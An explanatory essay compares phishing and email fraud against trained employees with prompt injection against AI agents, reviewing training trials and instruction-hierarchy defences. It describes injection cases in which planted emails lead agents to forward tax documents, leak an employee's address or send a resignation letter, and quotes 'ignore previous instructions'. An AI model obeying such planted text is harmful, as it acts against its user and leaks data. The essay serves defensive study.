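# Social engineering of trained employees as evidence about AI agents that read untrusted text

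## What is the argument from deceived employees to AI agents?

Social engineering is deceiving or pressuring a person into doing something harmful, without breaking any software. For example, an attacker might call an office, claim to be from the IT department and ask for a password. In phishing, a common written form, the attacker sends a deceptive message to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up credentials. The story in the message, such as a change to the company's vacation policy, is called the lure. In business email compromise (BEC), the fraudster poses as an executive, a colleague or a supplier, or takes over that person's real account, to redirect money or data. A typical case is an email telling the accounts department that a supplier has changed its bank. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), social engineering was the second most common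 pattern in Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, at 17%.

Employees who receive phishing messages usually know whom they work for. An accounts clerk knows who her manager is, and she knows that a stranger emailing her is not her manager. Many employers also train their staff to spot deception and test them with harmless fake phishing messages, but some employees still click. Some researchers and companies draw a lesson from this about AI agents, which now read email and web pages for their users. Developers train these agents to rank instructions by who gave them.

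### An inbox with a hostile email

An agent here is a language model that can take actions as well as write text, such as sending an email, filling in a form or paying a bill. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's web browser with a built-in agent, gives an example. A user asks the agent to go through the unread mail and summarise the main points. The model calls its mail tool, which returns the messages. Their text is added to the same input as the user's request, and the model produces its next action from all of it. One message, from an attacker, contains an instruction to ignore the user's request and forward tax documents to an outside address. If the agent does so, the attack has worked, even though the user asked only for a summary and all the software ran as designed.

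Emails from strangers are untrusted text. The agent must read them to do its job, but the senders have no authority over it. A prompt injection is text placed in such material to make the agent do something its user or operator did not ask for. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the kind relevant here, called "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the model and only leaves text where the model will find it. Email was one of the delivery routes in the paper. In one demonstration, a mail assistant read a hostile message, went through the user's address book and sent the message on to the people in it.

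OpenAI tested its own browser agent using a second model trained to find the agent's weaknesses. This attacker model planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

Some injections are crude commands to ignore all previous instructions, but others resemble ordinary office messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one that outside researchers had reported the year before. It opens with pleasantries, refers to restructuring materials from last Thursday's meeting, and lists action items, including a request to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time.

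### Ranking instructions by their source

Organisations have an authority hierarchy, which sets out who may give whom binding instructions. The equivalent for a language model is an instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, argued that models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as their developer's, and proposed ranking instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first, the user's requests second, and text returned by tools, including web pages, search results and emails, last. The model should ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one, or refuse if it cannot proceed while ignoring it.

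They taught the model this ordering by example. For harmless instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For hostile instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without them. They treated any instruction found in a web page as hostile. They noted that a model that never followed lower-level instructions would be safe from these attacks but much worse at following instructions, so they had to balance the two. The trained model resisted attacks far better than before, including kinds absent from its training, but it also sometimes refused harmless requests.

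The model learns a tendency from many examples of whom to obey, and the developer hopes that this tendency will carry over to new cases. *The Instruction Hierarchy* covers three levels, and published training methods still cover no more than three or four, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

### Who draws the comparison

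Early commentators on prompt injection noticed its resemblance to social engineering. Pixel Envy's *Prompt Injection Attacks Against GPT-3*, a blog post about some of the first demonstrations, compared the attacks to social engineering of call-centre staff, whose employers train them not to give out a customer's address or card number. Techdirt's *Social Engineering Meets Hacking With Prompt Hacking* described a man who told a chatbot that his name was the credit card number on file, then asked for his name and got the number. The writer granted that this works differently from deceiving a human, but considered it "the same basic concept".

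AI laboratories took up the comparison in 2025. In August, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began a trial of its browser agent and explained the risk by comparing it to the phishing attempts people receive by email. In November, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) went further than a comparison and defined prompt injection as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". OpenAI has kept that definition on its standing page about prompt injection.

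The best-known statement is from 22 December 2025. In the post with the inbox example, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and the social engineering of people, and judged all of them "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expected to keep reducing the risk of prompt injection in practice by finding new attacks itself and retraining the agent against them. OpenAI did not give human failures as the reason for its prediction about prompt injection. The closest the post comes to giving a reason is its remark that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees "challenging".

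OpenAI's post of March 2026 gives the fullest version of the comparison, likening an agent to a customer-service employee who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The employee wants to act for the company and has rules to follow, but some customers lie about a missing refund or make threats. The company assumes that some of them will succeed, so it caps refunds. OpenAI recommended the same approach to AI agents. It also expected "a maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but warned that such a model may be impractical or too expensive for many uses.

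He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, wrote that the logic of attacks on people "naturally extends" to agents, and built a test on that assumption. Their attacker could reach the agent only by sending it messages, as a fraudster reaches a person, and it succeeded at least sometimes against every model they tried.

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an IEEE Spectrum essay by Schneier and Raghavan, compares people with AI models to show how they differ. They ask why a drive-through worker does not hand over the contents of the cash drawer when a customer orders a cheeseburger and tells him to ignore previous instructions. They answer that people have instincts, social habits and workplace procedures that present models lack. They concede that con artists fool people all the time, and cite a caller who posed as a police officer and talked restaurant managers into strip-searching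 their employees. They are inconsistent about whether the problem is permanent. They call prompt injection "unsolvable", but one paragraph later they say they do not know whether anyone can build an immune model when commands and untrusted text arrive through the same channel.

Wallace and colleagues had instead compared the language model to an operating system, in which ordinary programs cannot run with the privileges of the core. They also pointed to older kinds of injection attack that engineers had solved by refusing to treat user input as privileged. Their comparison suggests that the problem can be fixed, while the employee comparison suggests that an organisation has to live with it. The Decoder, a technology news site, complained that OpenAI had used the employee comparison to make failure sound acceptable.

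### The argument in steps

The comparison usually takes up a sentence or two. Written out as an argument, it runs like this:

1. Employees have a clear chain of authority. They know who may give them binding instructions, and they know that the author of an outside email may not.
2. Their employers train them to recognise and resist outsiders who try to deceive them.
3. They still do what the deceiver wants at a measurable rate.
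4. AI agents are like employees in the relevant respects. Developers give them a ranking of instructions and train them to keep to it, and their work obliges them to read what outsiders write.
5. Therefore AI agents will also keep failing at some rate.

A failure rate is the share of deceptive messages that lead to the harmful action, or the share of people or agents tested who take it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), citing earlier work, puts people's susceptibility to phishing in controlled simulations at roughly 9% to 20%. In the last step, "keep" refers to the residual failure rate, which is the rate that remains after training and other defences.

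People often draw two different conclusions from this argument together. The more modest one is that knowing whom to obey is not enough to make someone immune to deception. A single counterexample establishes this: an employee who knew who her superiors were but was still tricked into sending money. Such employees exist, so the general rule that anyone with a clear chain of authority cannot be deceived into acting against it is false. This conclusion doesn't depend on any similarity between employees and language models. Someone could still hold that the rule is true of machines, but would then have to say what a machine has, besides a ranking of whom to obey, that the employee lacked.

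The strong conclusion is a prediction that no training will bring the failure rate of AI agents to zero. A counterexample alone cannot support that prediction. It requires the fourth premise, that agents resemble employees in whatever makes employees fail, and therefore some explanation of why employees fail. The inference to software would fail if the cause were tiredness at the end of a shift, but it would hold up fairly well if the cause were having to act on messages whose truth the reader cannot check. The evidence about employees also covers only the training that employers have actually given, so concluding that no training will ever suffice requires a further inference, even for people.

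One can accept the strong conclusion without relying on the argument from deceived employees. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who expected prompt injection to remain a long-term problem because the technology is probabilistic, opaque and easy to steer. His reasoning did not involve employees, so it would be unaffected if the comparison with them failed.

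### Why a low rate is not immunity

Both conclusions concern immunity, which means never failing on any possible message. A test can cover only some messages. Suppose an agent fails on a share *p* of the messages in a large pool, and a tester draws *n* of them at random. The chance that the tester sees no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, that chance is about 5%. So a test of 300 messages with no failures doesn't rule out, by the usual 5% standard, a true failure rate of just under 1%.

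The calculation is also too optimistic, because attackers write new messages and keep the ones that work rather than drawing at random. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six email agents on phishing messages from public collections, several of which date from 2005 to 2008. The agents caught every message and complied with none. The researchers then had another model write new phishing emails and revise its approach according to how each agent responded. Four of the six agents did markedly worse against the adapted messages, while the other two held up fairly well, so an agent's perfect result on the old messages did not show that it would resist new ones.

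Developers openly acknowledge that some prompt injections still succeed. The attack success rate is how often an AI system fails in a prompt-injection test, and it means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attacker had. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.5 model in a browser, with improved safeguards on and an attacker allowed 100 attempts in each test environment. The company wrote that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune.

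An agent could also lack immunity and still go years without failing in actual use. There may be some possible email that would fool it, but one so peculiar that no attacker ever finds it. Anyone who predicts a residual failure rate is therefore also claiming that attackers will find messages that work, and will find them often enough for somebody to count.

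## How often do trained employees still fall for phishing, and why does training change so little?

Employers usually measure how often staff fall for phishing by sending them fake phishing emails and counting who clicks. In most of these simulations, an employee who clicks immediately sees a page that explains the mistake and gives tips for next time, which is called embedded training. Clicks can fall for reasons other than training, such as a run of unconvincing emails, so to test whether it works, an employer has to send the same emails in the same months to some staff who don't receive the training. Few employers do this, but UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system, did in 2023.

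### The San Diego trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed the results for 19,789 full-time hospital employees, from doctors and nurses to finance and IT staff. The hospital divided them at random into five groups of just under 4,000 and sent everyone a fake phishing email each month for eight months, varying the order within each group. Members of the control group who clicked saw an ordinary "404" error page that did not mention phishing. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page. Two of the pages gave tips as static text, and two were interactive and asked questions about a sample email. One page of each kind was generic, and the other used the email the employee had just clicked.

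Ten different emails went out. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked the link in each.

| What the email claimed | No embedded training | Four trained groups (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Your Outlook account is suspended | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Hackers have stolen your password | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits is opening | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Someone has shared a document with you | 9.6% | 6.4–7.5% |
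| A doctor has sent a file for review | 9.9% | 8.5–9.4% |
| A document awaits your signature | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| The building evacuation plan has changed | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| You have a speeding ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| The dress code has changed | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| The vacation policy has changed | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The choice of email affected the failure rate far more than the training did. With all five groups combined, the rate ranged from 1.8% for the suspended-account email to 30.8% for the vacation-policy email. Even an email's subject was a poor guide to how many people would fall for it. The benefits and vacation emails both claimed to come from human resources and concerned staff entitlements, but four times as many people fell for the vacation email.

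Training lowered the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points on average. Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for the email, the month, the order of the emails and each employee's earlier failures. The odds ratio was 0.905, meaning that the odds of clicking (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) were about 9.5% lower in the trained groups. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.863 to 0.950, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The benefit was small and varied by email. Trained staff fell for the stolen-password email about a third as often as the control group. Training made no visible difference to the vacation email, and one trained group did slightly worse on it than the control group.

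The control group also had some training. Its members had to take the hospital's annual security course, like everyone else, and some may have guessed from the error page what had happened.

That course, a set of videos and quizzes with a good deal about social engineering, did not appear to help either. Everyone had to take it, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and Ho and colleagues looked instead at how long ago each person had finished it. Earlier studies had found that people's scores on security quizzes fall back to their old level within four or five months. If the course's benefit faded in the same way, people who had taken it recently should have clicked less. But people who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue to repeat it, and the odds ratio for each further 30 days since the course was 0.998 (confidence interval 0.996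 to 1.000). This is weaker evidence than the trial of embedded training, because a course with a small but permanent benefit would produce the same result.

### Training that few people took

Embedded training reaches only the people who click. In a typical month of the San Diego study, about 10% of staff clicked, so roughly 90% of the trained groups received no lesson. People who pass one test can still need the lesson, because many fail a later one. By the end of the study, more than half of all staff had clicked at least once, and hundreds had avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

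Over half of all sessions on the training page ended within ten seconds. Depending on the version, between 37% and 51% registered no time at all, although software that blocks scripts may account for some of these. Employees reached the end and pressed the button to mark the training as complete in 24% of sessions. Since about 10% of employees in the trained groups clicked in a typical month, only two or three in every hundred completed any training that month. Fatigue does not seem to be the reason, because people seeing a page for the first time completed it 23% of the time, and people who had seen one before completed it 24% of the time.

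The 1.7-point figure measures the effect of offering embedded training. Comparing whole groups, including employees who never saw a training page, is the right way to run such a trial because random assignment keeps the groups alike. But the result averages over a few people who took the training, more who glanced at it, and a majority who in any given month never saw it. Much of the San Diego result is therefore evidence about training that employees barely received, so it doesn't show the most that training can do.

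Among employees assigned to the interactive training pages, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than those who had not. Completion was optional, so the employees who finished may have been more careful with email to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because employees who completed a static page showed no such advantage over those who did not.

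That reply is weaker than it looks, because the employees who completed the interactive pages may simply have been more conscientious than those who completed the static ones. Employees had to answer every question to complete an interactive page, but only had to reach the bottom and press a button to complete a static one. For the generic versions, the completion rate was 15.6% for interactive pages and 32.6% for static pages.

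Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Each additional static training session an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. Only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions, so some of this association must reflect their existing tendency to click, even though the model adjusted for their earlier failures.

Laboratory studies have mostly found that training helps. In one study that Ho and colleagues review, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material, far longer than almost anyone at the hospital did. These studies give some reason to think that training works better on people who pay attention to it. However, participants are often explicitly asked to sort good emails from bad, which makes them more alert than they would be on an ordinary working morning.

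### When employees have to finish the course

Compulsory training should work much better if the only problem were that employees skip the material. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested this at an American financial technology company, which assigned employees to groups at random before sending any fake emails. Of those who completed the study, 6,023 took a video course with a quiz and 6,026 took the same course followed by exercises on sample phishing emails. A control group of 462 had no training until the study was over. Each person then received one of 19 fake emails within three months.

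In the trained groups, 10.5% of people clicked, compared with 9.8% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The exercises made hardly any difference, with 10.4% clicking after them and 10.6% after the videos alone. All 12,049 trained people had completed their course, so low uptake can't explain this result as it might the one at San Diego, though people can complete a compulsory course without paying attention.

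The control group was small because the company had to train most of its staff on time for regulatory reasons, so the trial's estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from a click rate about two points lower among trained staff to one about three and a half points higher. That range includes the 1.7-point benefit found at San Diego. The trial makes a large average benefit from a completed course unlikely, but its data can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

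Rozema and Davis also graded their emails for difficulty on the Phish Scale, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The scale rates an email by how many visible warning signs it contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

Training seemed to help with the hard emails. Between easy emails and hard ones, the gap between trained and untrained staff shifted by more than nine percentage points in favour of trained staff. Rozema and Davis report no significant interaction between training and difficulty, even though their p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But if the company spread the emails evenly, only about 170 untrained people received a hard one, so the result depends on a few dozen clicks. The pattern would also be surprising given the San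 Diego study, where training made no difference to clicks on the most successful email. Someone should repeat the comparison with a larger control group.

Training for the people who fail most often has also shown little benefit, though the tests have been weak. In a study that Ho and colleagues cite, another American healthcare system required employees who had failed at least five simulations to take an intensive course. They still failed more often than their colleagues in the next five simulations. But nobody compared them with equally prone employees who had not taken the course, so the course may still have helped.

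### Reminders and attention

Two trials by researchers at ETH Zurich suggest another reason why training does so little. For the first, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun spent 15 months following 14,733 employees of a company with logistics, transport and finance businesses. The company sent each employee eight fake phishing emails. Only half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one, for example by entering a password on a fake website.

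The half with training did worse. They clicked on 3,593 emails (roughly 6.1%), while the other half clicked on 3,087 (roughly 5.2%). They went on to take a dangerous step, such as entering a password or enabling a malicious attachment, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the other half. In the half with training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the half without.

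Nobody had to read the page, so this too is evidence about the effect of offering training. Still, training that people ignore should make no difference, and this training seems to have done harm. Lain and colleagues used a questionnaire to look for a reason. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have mistaken the page for a security system that had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people approached gave complete answers, so this explanation is just a plausible guess. In later interviews at a Swiss company, one employee did describe making that mistake.

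Those interviews belong to the second trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), which tested the lesson separately from the reminder that comes with being caught. The Swiss company sent 4,554 employees three fake emails, at least two weeks apart. Some of those who entered their login details were shown a training page. Others saw no page but received an email from the IT department the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group received neither the page nor the warning.

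The warning worked at least as well as the training page. Among people who failed at least one test before the last, 7.9% of the control group entered their details all three times, compared with 0.7% of those shown the training page and 1.5% of those shown the warning. The share who clicked on all three emails was 15.0% in the control group, 12.6% with the page and 6.6% with the warning, and the page's results on clicks did not differ significantly from the control group's. These groups were small. The 7.9% was ten people out of 127, and the 0.7% was one person out of 151.

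Employees in the warning group who failed a second time had to take the training, and a manager checked that they did. Afterwards, they did no better than people who had also failed twice but had no training. This is a weak test, because the trial had only three emails and at most one was left after the training to show any improvement.

The interviews help explain why teaching added so little. Lain and colleagues spoke to 25 volunteers, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests. Almost none had gone through the training material. Some said they had no time, and others closed the page once they realised the email had been a test. The few who had read it said they already knew what it told them, even though they had fallen for every email. One described working through a crowded inbox: "You just click: Next, next, next". The volunteers did value being reminded from time to time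 that phishing exists. Since the trial always paired the reminder with either a lesson or a threat, it can't show what a reminder alone would do.

The trials may disagree because reminders wear off. Lain and colleagues point out that trials that found no benefit had spaced their emails further apart. The first ETH trial spread eight emails over 15 months, and training appeared to do harm. The San Diego trial sent one a month and found a small benefit. The second ETH trial sent one about every two weeks and found a clearer benefit, at least for passwords. This pattern is consistent with reminders wearing off, but the three trials differ in too many other ways to establish a trend.

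Failures caused by hurry and a full inbox may not carry over to AI agents, but hurry can't explain all the failures. San Diego staff were presumably as busy when the stolen-password email arrived as when the vacation email did, yet they clicked on the vacation email about 16 times as often. Some messages are much more convincing than others to the same people under the same pressure.

### More favourable evidence

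Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging results in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed over 1,300 employees of 20 companies owned by one European holding company through 2024. Each employee received up to ten fake emails. Anyone who clicked a link, downloaded a file or entered data had to complete a short course before resuming normal work, so the training did reach the people who failed. In January, before training began, 8.5% of emails led to an unsafe action. The rate fell to 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% over the last quarter. Tóth and colleagues conclude that sustained training halved the failure rate.

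There was no untrained control group, so the effect of training can't be separated from everything else that changed during the year. Failures were low in August partly because about a quarter of the staff were on leave in any given week that summer. The companies also hired in batches, and in those periods new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of the failures. Training may have helped the longer-serving staff, or the newcomers may not yet have known what a normal company email looks like.

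The emails also changed. Failure rates for the 31 templates ranged from zero to 36.0%, the highest being for a notice that a colleague had mentioned the recipient in a work-tracking tool. Three templates had seasonal subjects, with failure rates of 5.5% for a Halloween raffle, 2.3% for a holiday gift and 1.6% for Black Friday deals. If the companies sent these in season, they made up about a third of the last quarter's mailings and would have lowered its average failure rate. The San Diego results show how misleading a trend can be without a control group. If the hospital had sent the vacation email in the first month and the stolen-password email in the last, it could have reported a fall from about 31% to 2% even if employees had learned nothing.

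As a second piece of evidence, Tóth and colleagues report that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again. Chance alone would produce a similar figure. If every employee received ten emails and had the same 5.1% chance of failing on each, the year's average, about 41% would fail at least once and about 32% would fail exactly once. So about 78% of the people who failed would fail only once, even if none of them learned anything.

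Compulsory lessons straight after each mistake may well have cut the failure rate, but the same figures could have come about if the lessons had a much smaller effect than the decline suggests, or perhaps none. Even if training caused the whole decline, about one email in 24 still worked at the end of a year of monthly tests and compulsory lessons.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, used statistical methods to make up for the lack of a control group. Their data covered 17 campaigns that a large research university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. After clicking on one email, and so seeing a training page, employees clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% after not clicking. That gap is weak evidence about the effect of training, because the people who received it were already more inclined to click.

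Hydari and colleagues used two methods to separate the effect of a click from an employee's existing tendency to click. They reweighted the records so that employees who clicked on a given email and those who did not had similar histories of clicking and reporting. They also allowed each employee a stable personal tendency to click and estimated how much of the repeated clicking it explained. They estimated that clicking on one email and being shown its training page raised the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

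Most repeat clicking therefore reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and then being taught made employees somewhat more likely, on average, to click again. Everyone who clicked was shown a training page, so the estimate can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the click. If clicking once makes another click more likely, the lesson may have helped, but not by enough to cancel that effect.

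The paper's hopeful finding is that some page designs were associated with little or no increase in later clicking. These were pages that dealt with emotions or mental shortcuts, and pages that urged employees to report suspicious email. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email were associated with a slightly larger increase, and one of San Diego's static pages was of this type. But the university paired each of its 17 emails with one page, so these comparisons rest on few designs, and the effect of a page is hard to separate from the effect of its email.

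Employees who engaged with the page were also more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that people become bolder when they learn that a mistake has no consequences for them. One of the Swiss interviewees fits this description, and reported opening both emails despite being certain they were bad.

### Why Verizon's figure is so much lower

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches gives a median click rate of 1.4% for phishing simulations. At San Diego, the rate across all the emails was about 12.7%, nine times as high. Other large studies found rates closer to San Diego's, with 12.5% at the university and 10.4% at the financial technology company. The rate in the first ETH trial was 5.7%, but two thirds of those employees saw a warning banner on the fake emails, and the rest clicked on about 10%.

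The choice of email could account for most of the gap. Two of San Diego's ten emails, both about account problems, drew clicks from only about 1.8% of recipients. If the hospital had sent only those two, its result would have looked much like Verizon's. Ten of the 31 European templates also had click rates below 2%. Training isn't necessary to explain rates this low, since San Diego's control group clicked on the suspended-account email only 1.6% of the time.

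Employers choose the emails for their own phishing simulations, and some have a target click rate. Rozema and Davis warn that an organisation aiming for around 2% may reach it by sending easy emails, which give it a false idea of how its staff would cope with a skilled attacker.

A median is the middle value, so a minority of very successful emails or very vulnerable organisations hardly affects it. In the European study, the median template had a failure rate of 2.9%, while the rate over all emails sent was 5.1%. The choice of average can explain only part of the difference from San Diego, where the median failure rate for the ten emails was about 9.4%.

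An employer that includes dormant accounts and blocked emails in its totals will also report a lower click rate for the same behaviour. The San Diego researchers excluded inactive accounts and people who had not logged in during the study, because someone who never opens email can't click on it. The hospital set its filters to let the fake emails through. Twice, a mistake in the settings caused the filters to quarantine nearly all of one group's emails, and the researchers left those results out.

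Verizon's 1.4% happens to equal Anthropic's figure for its browser agent, but Anthropic's attacker could try 100 times in each test environment. An employee in a simulation usually faces one email at a time, written in advance and chosen by the employer. In the San Diego study, results ranged from under 2% to over 30% depending on the email.

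## Does a clear chain of authority protect people, or give the deceiver something to imitate?

The two emails that caught the most people at San Diego both announced a new rule at work, one on vacation and the other on dress. An employee who clicked to read the vacation policy probably thought her employer had sent it, and reading such notices is part of her job. She was mistaken about who wrote the email, not about whose wishes came first, and she could have made that mistake while knowing exactly who her superiors were.

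### Three ways a hierarchy fails

A deceiver can get round an organisation's hierarchy by posing as a superior. Say an accounts clerk receives an email in the finance director's name, asking her to wire the deposit for a company purchase. The finance director has the authority to order such payments, so paying would be correct if he had written the email. If the email is fake and she pays, her only mistake is about who sent it.

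A deceiver can also supply false facts without claiming any authority. Suppose a genuine contractor bills a company for forty hours he never worked. The clerk believes the invoice and pays it, following only her manager's instruction to pay contractors for their work.

In a failure of precedence, the employee knows that a request comes from an outsider but follows it even though it breaks the employer's rules. For example, a courier asks a receptionist to let him into the server room to leave a heavy box. She knows that he is a courier and that the company bars visitors from the room, but he insists and she opens the door.

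A ranking of sources determines whose instruction to follow when two conflict. The clerk followed her ranking both times. She paid the fake finance director because finance directors outrank clerks, and in the contractor's case no instructions conflicted. Stricter obedience to the company would have protected the receptionist, who did not follow her ranking, but it could make the clerk easier to defraud, because someone who never questions the finance director will not question a good imitation of him either.

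A company can tell its staff to treat every emailed order as if it came from a stranger until they confirm it. That helps, but the rule concerns evidence of identity rather than rank, and employees still have to judge what counts as confirmation. Developers of AI agents do something similar when they rank text by the channel it came through, as Wallace and colleagues did. An email stays at the bottom of that ranking even if it is signed by the chief executive. An agent that followed the ranking perfectly would take no orders from an impostor, but it might still believe what he wrote. For example, if its user has asked it to pay any invoice the finance director has approved, it has to decide whether an email reporting his approval is genuine.

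### A payment fraud from the employee's side

In business email compromise, fraudsters often use a company's hierarchy to deceive its employees. According to the FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam*, a public warning with figures up to the end of 2016, they study a company until they know which employees make wire transfers and what procedures they follow. Some send phishing emails beforehand to learn names or travel dates.

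The clerk who makes the transfers might then receive an email in the finance director's name late on a Friday, while he is travelling. The fraudsters have either broken into his account or used an address that differs from his by a single character. Writing as him, they request an urgent transfer to a bank she has not used before, give a business reason, and ask her not to discuss it because the deal is confidential. Payments like this are her job, the company normally makes them by wire, and the director is one of the few people who can order them, so she sends the money. The receiving account may belong to a go-between, recruited through some other scam, who quickly moves the money abroad.

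The director's name gave the clerk a reason to obey, while the deadline and the secrecy kept her from asking anyone else. Neither was very strange, since senior people do sometimes have urgent and confidential business. According to the FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide*, criminals typically use authority this way, to press targets to act quickly or secretly. The clerk could probably have exposed the fraud by calling the director on a number she already had, but she would have had to doubt the email enough to call.

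The earlier warning describes five versions of the fraud, only one of which involves posing as an executive who wants a payment. Some fraudsters use an executive's account to ask the personnel department for employees' tax forms. Some pose as a long-standing supplier whose bank details have changed. Some break into an employee's personal email and send the company's business contacts fake requests for payment. Others telephone, claiming to be lawyers handling a confidential matter, often at the end of the day or week, when banks abroad are about to close.

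The two versions with an executive depend on the victim's own chain of command. The supplier has no authority over the clerk, who pays him because her employer wants suppliers paid. The lawyer falls between these cases because he is an outsider but implies that someone senior has hired him. A clerk who skips the usual payment procedure on his word has let an outsider override a company rule.

Some victims told the FBI that they had recognised and avoided the payment version of the scam but then fallen for the one about tax forms. Both versions used an executive's name. These employees seem to have learned to distrust a particular story and were still fooled by a new one.

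The FBI also advises companies to be careful about posting job duties, details of their hierarchy and out-of-office notices online. The advice makes sense only if knowing who answers to whom helps a fraudster. Rash (2019), in *FBI Crime Report Lists Business Email Compromise as Top Scam*, went further, describing the fraud as aimed at organisations that depend on unquestioning obedience to supervisors. That is a journalist's judgement, and the FBI's account gives it little support. The bureau wrote that nobody really knows how the fraudsters choose their victims, and it saw no sign that they favoured any one sector. Supporting Rash's claim would require comparing losses at companies with strict and relaxed hierarchies.

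### What the FBI's figures count

Victims of online crime can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, known as IC3. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals for business email compromise:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion |

From 2024 to 2025, complaints rose by about 16% and losses by about 10%, so the average loss per complaint fell from about $129,000 to $123,000. In 2025, the fraud accounted for about 2.5% of all complaints to IC3 but nearly 15% of the money lost, and only investment fraud cost victims more.

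None of this gives a failure rate, because nobody counts the attempts. The complaints would imply that roughly one in ten attempts succeeded if fraudsters made 250,000 in 2025, but one in a thousand if they made 25 million. The rise since 2024 is just as hard to interpret. Fraudsters may have tried more often or become more convincing, or victims may have become more willing to report fraud. Companies embarrassed by a loss may not report it, and some victims file more than one complaint.

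The totals also include people who were not at work, because the FBI's definition covers private individuals as well as businesses. One 2025 case in the report involved an elderly Missouri resident who was buying a property. A message that seemed to come from the title company, which handles the closing of a sale, gave instructions to wire over $1.3 million to an account whose owner had fallen for a different scam. The published totals also do not separate trained employees from untrained ones.

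The figures establish that the deception works thousands of times a year, often on people who handle payments for a living. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) counted 305,033 incidents worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023, using complaints, police reports and filings from banks. Skilled attackers who can choose among many companies may need only a low success rate to produce totals like these.

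### The video call at Arup

The best-known recent case began in mid-January 2024, when a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*, the message said that a secret transaction had to go through. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call that appeared to include the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

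Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) and other reporters that the fraudsters had impersonated everyone on the call except the victim. *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator, does not name Arup but reports that police believed the fraudsters had generated the meeting in advance from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice, so the employee could not have had a real conversation with anyone in it. The fraudsters gave their instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext, and sent the rest of the payment details by instant message. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million.

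Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that he would call the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". The fraudsters had not broken into any of the company's systems. Greig said staff believed they were carrying out genuine transactions.

The fraud depended on the employee knowing who his superiors were. He would presumably have ignored a stranger who asked him for HK$200 million. His initial suspicion was correct, but he dropped it after seeing and hearing people he took for senior colleagues. Most people recognise one another by sight and sound, and a few years earlier these would have been decent evidence of identity. This one case is enough to support the modest claim that a clear chain of authority does not make a person immune to deception.

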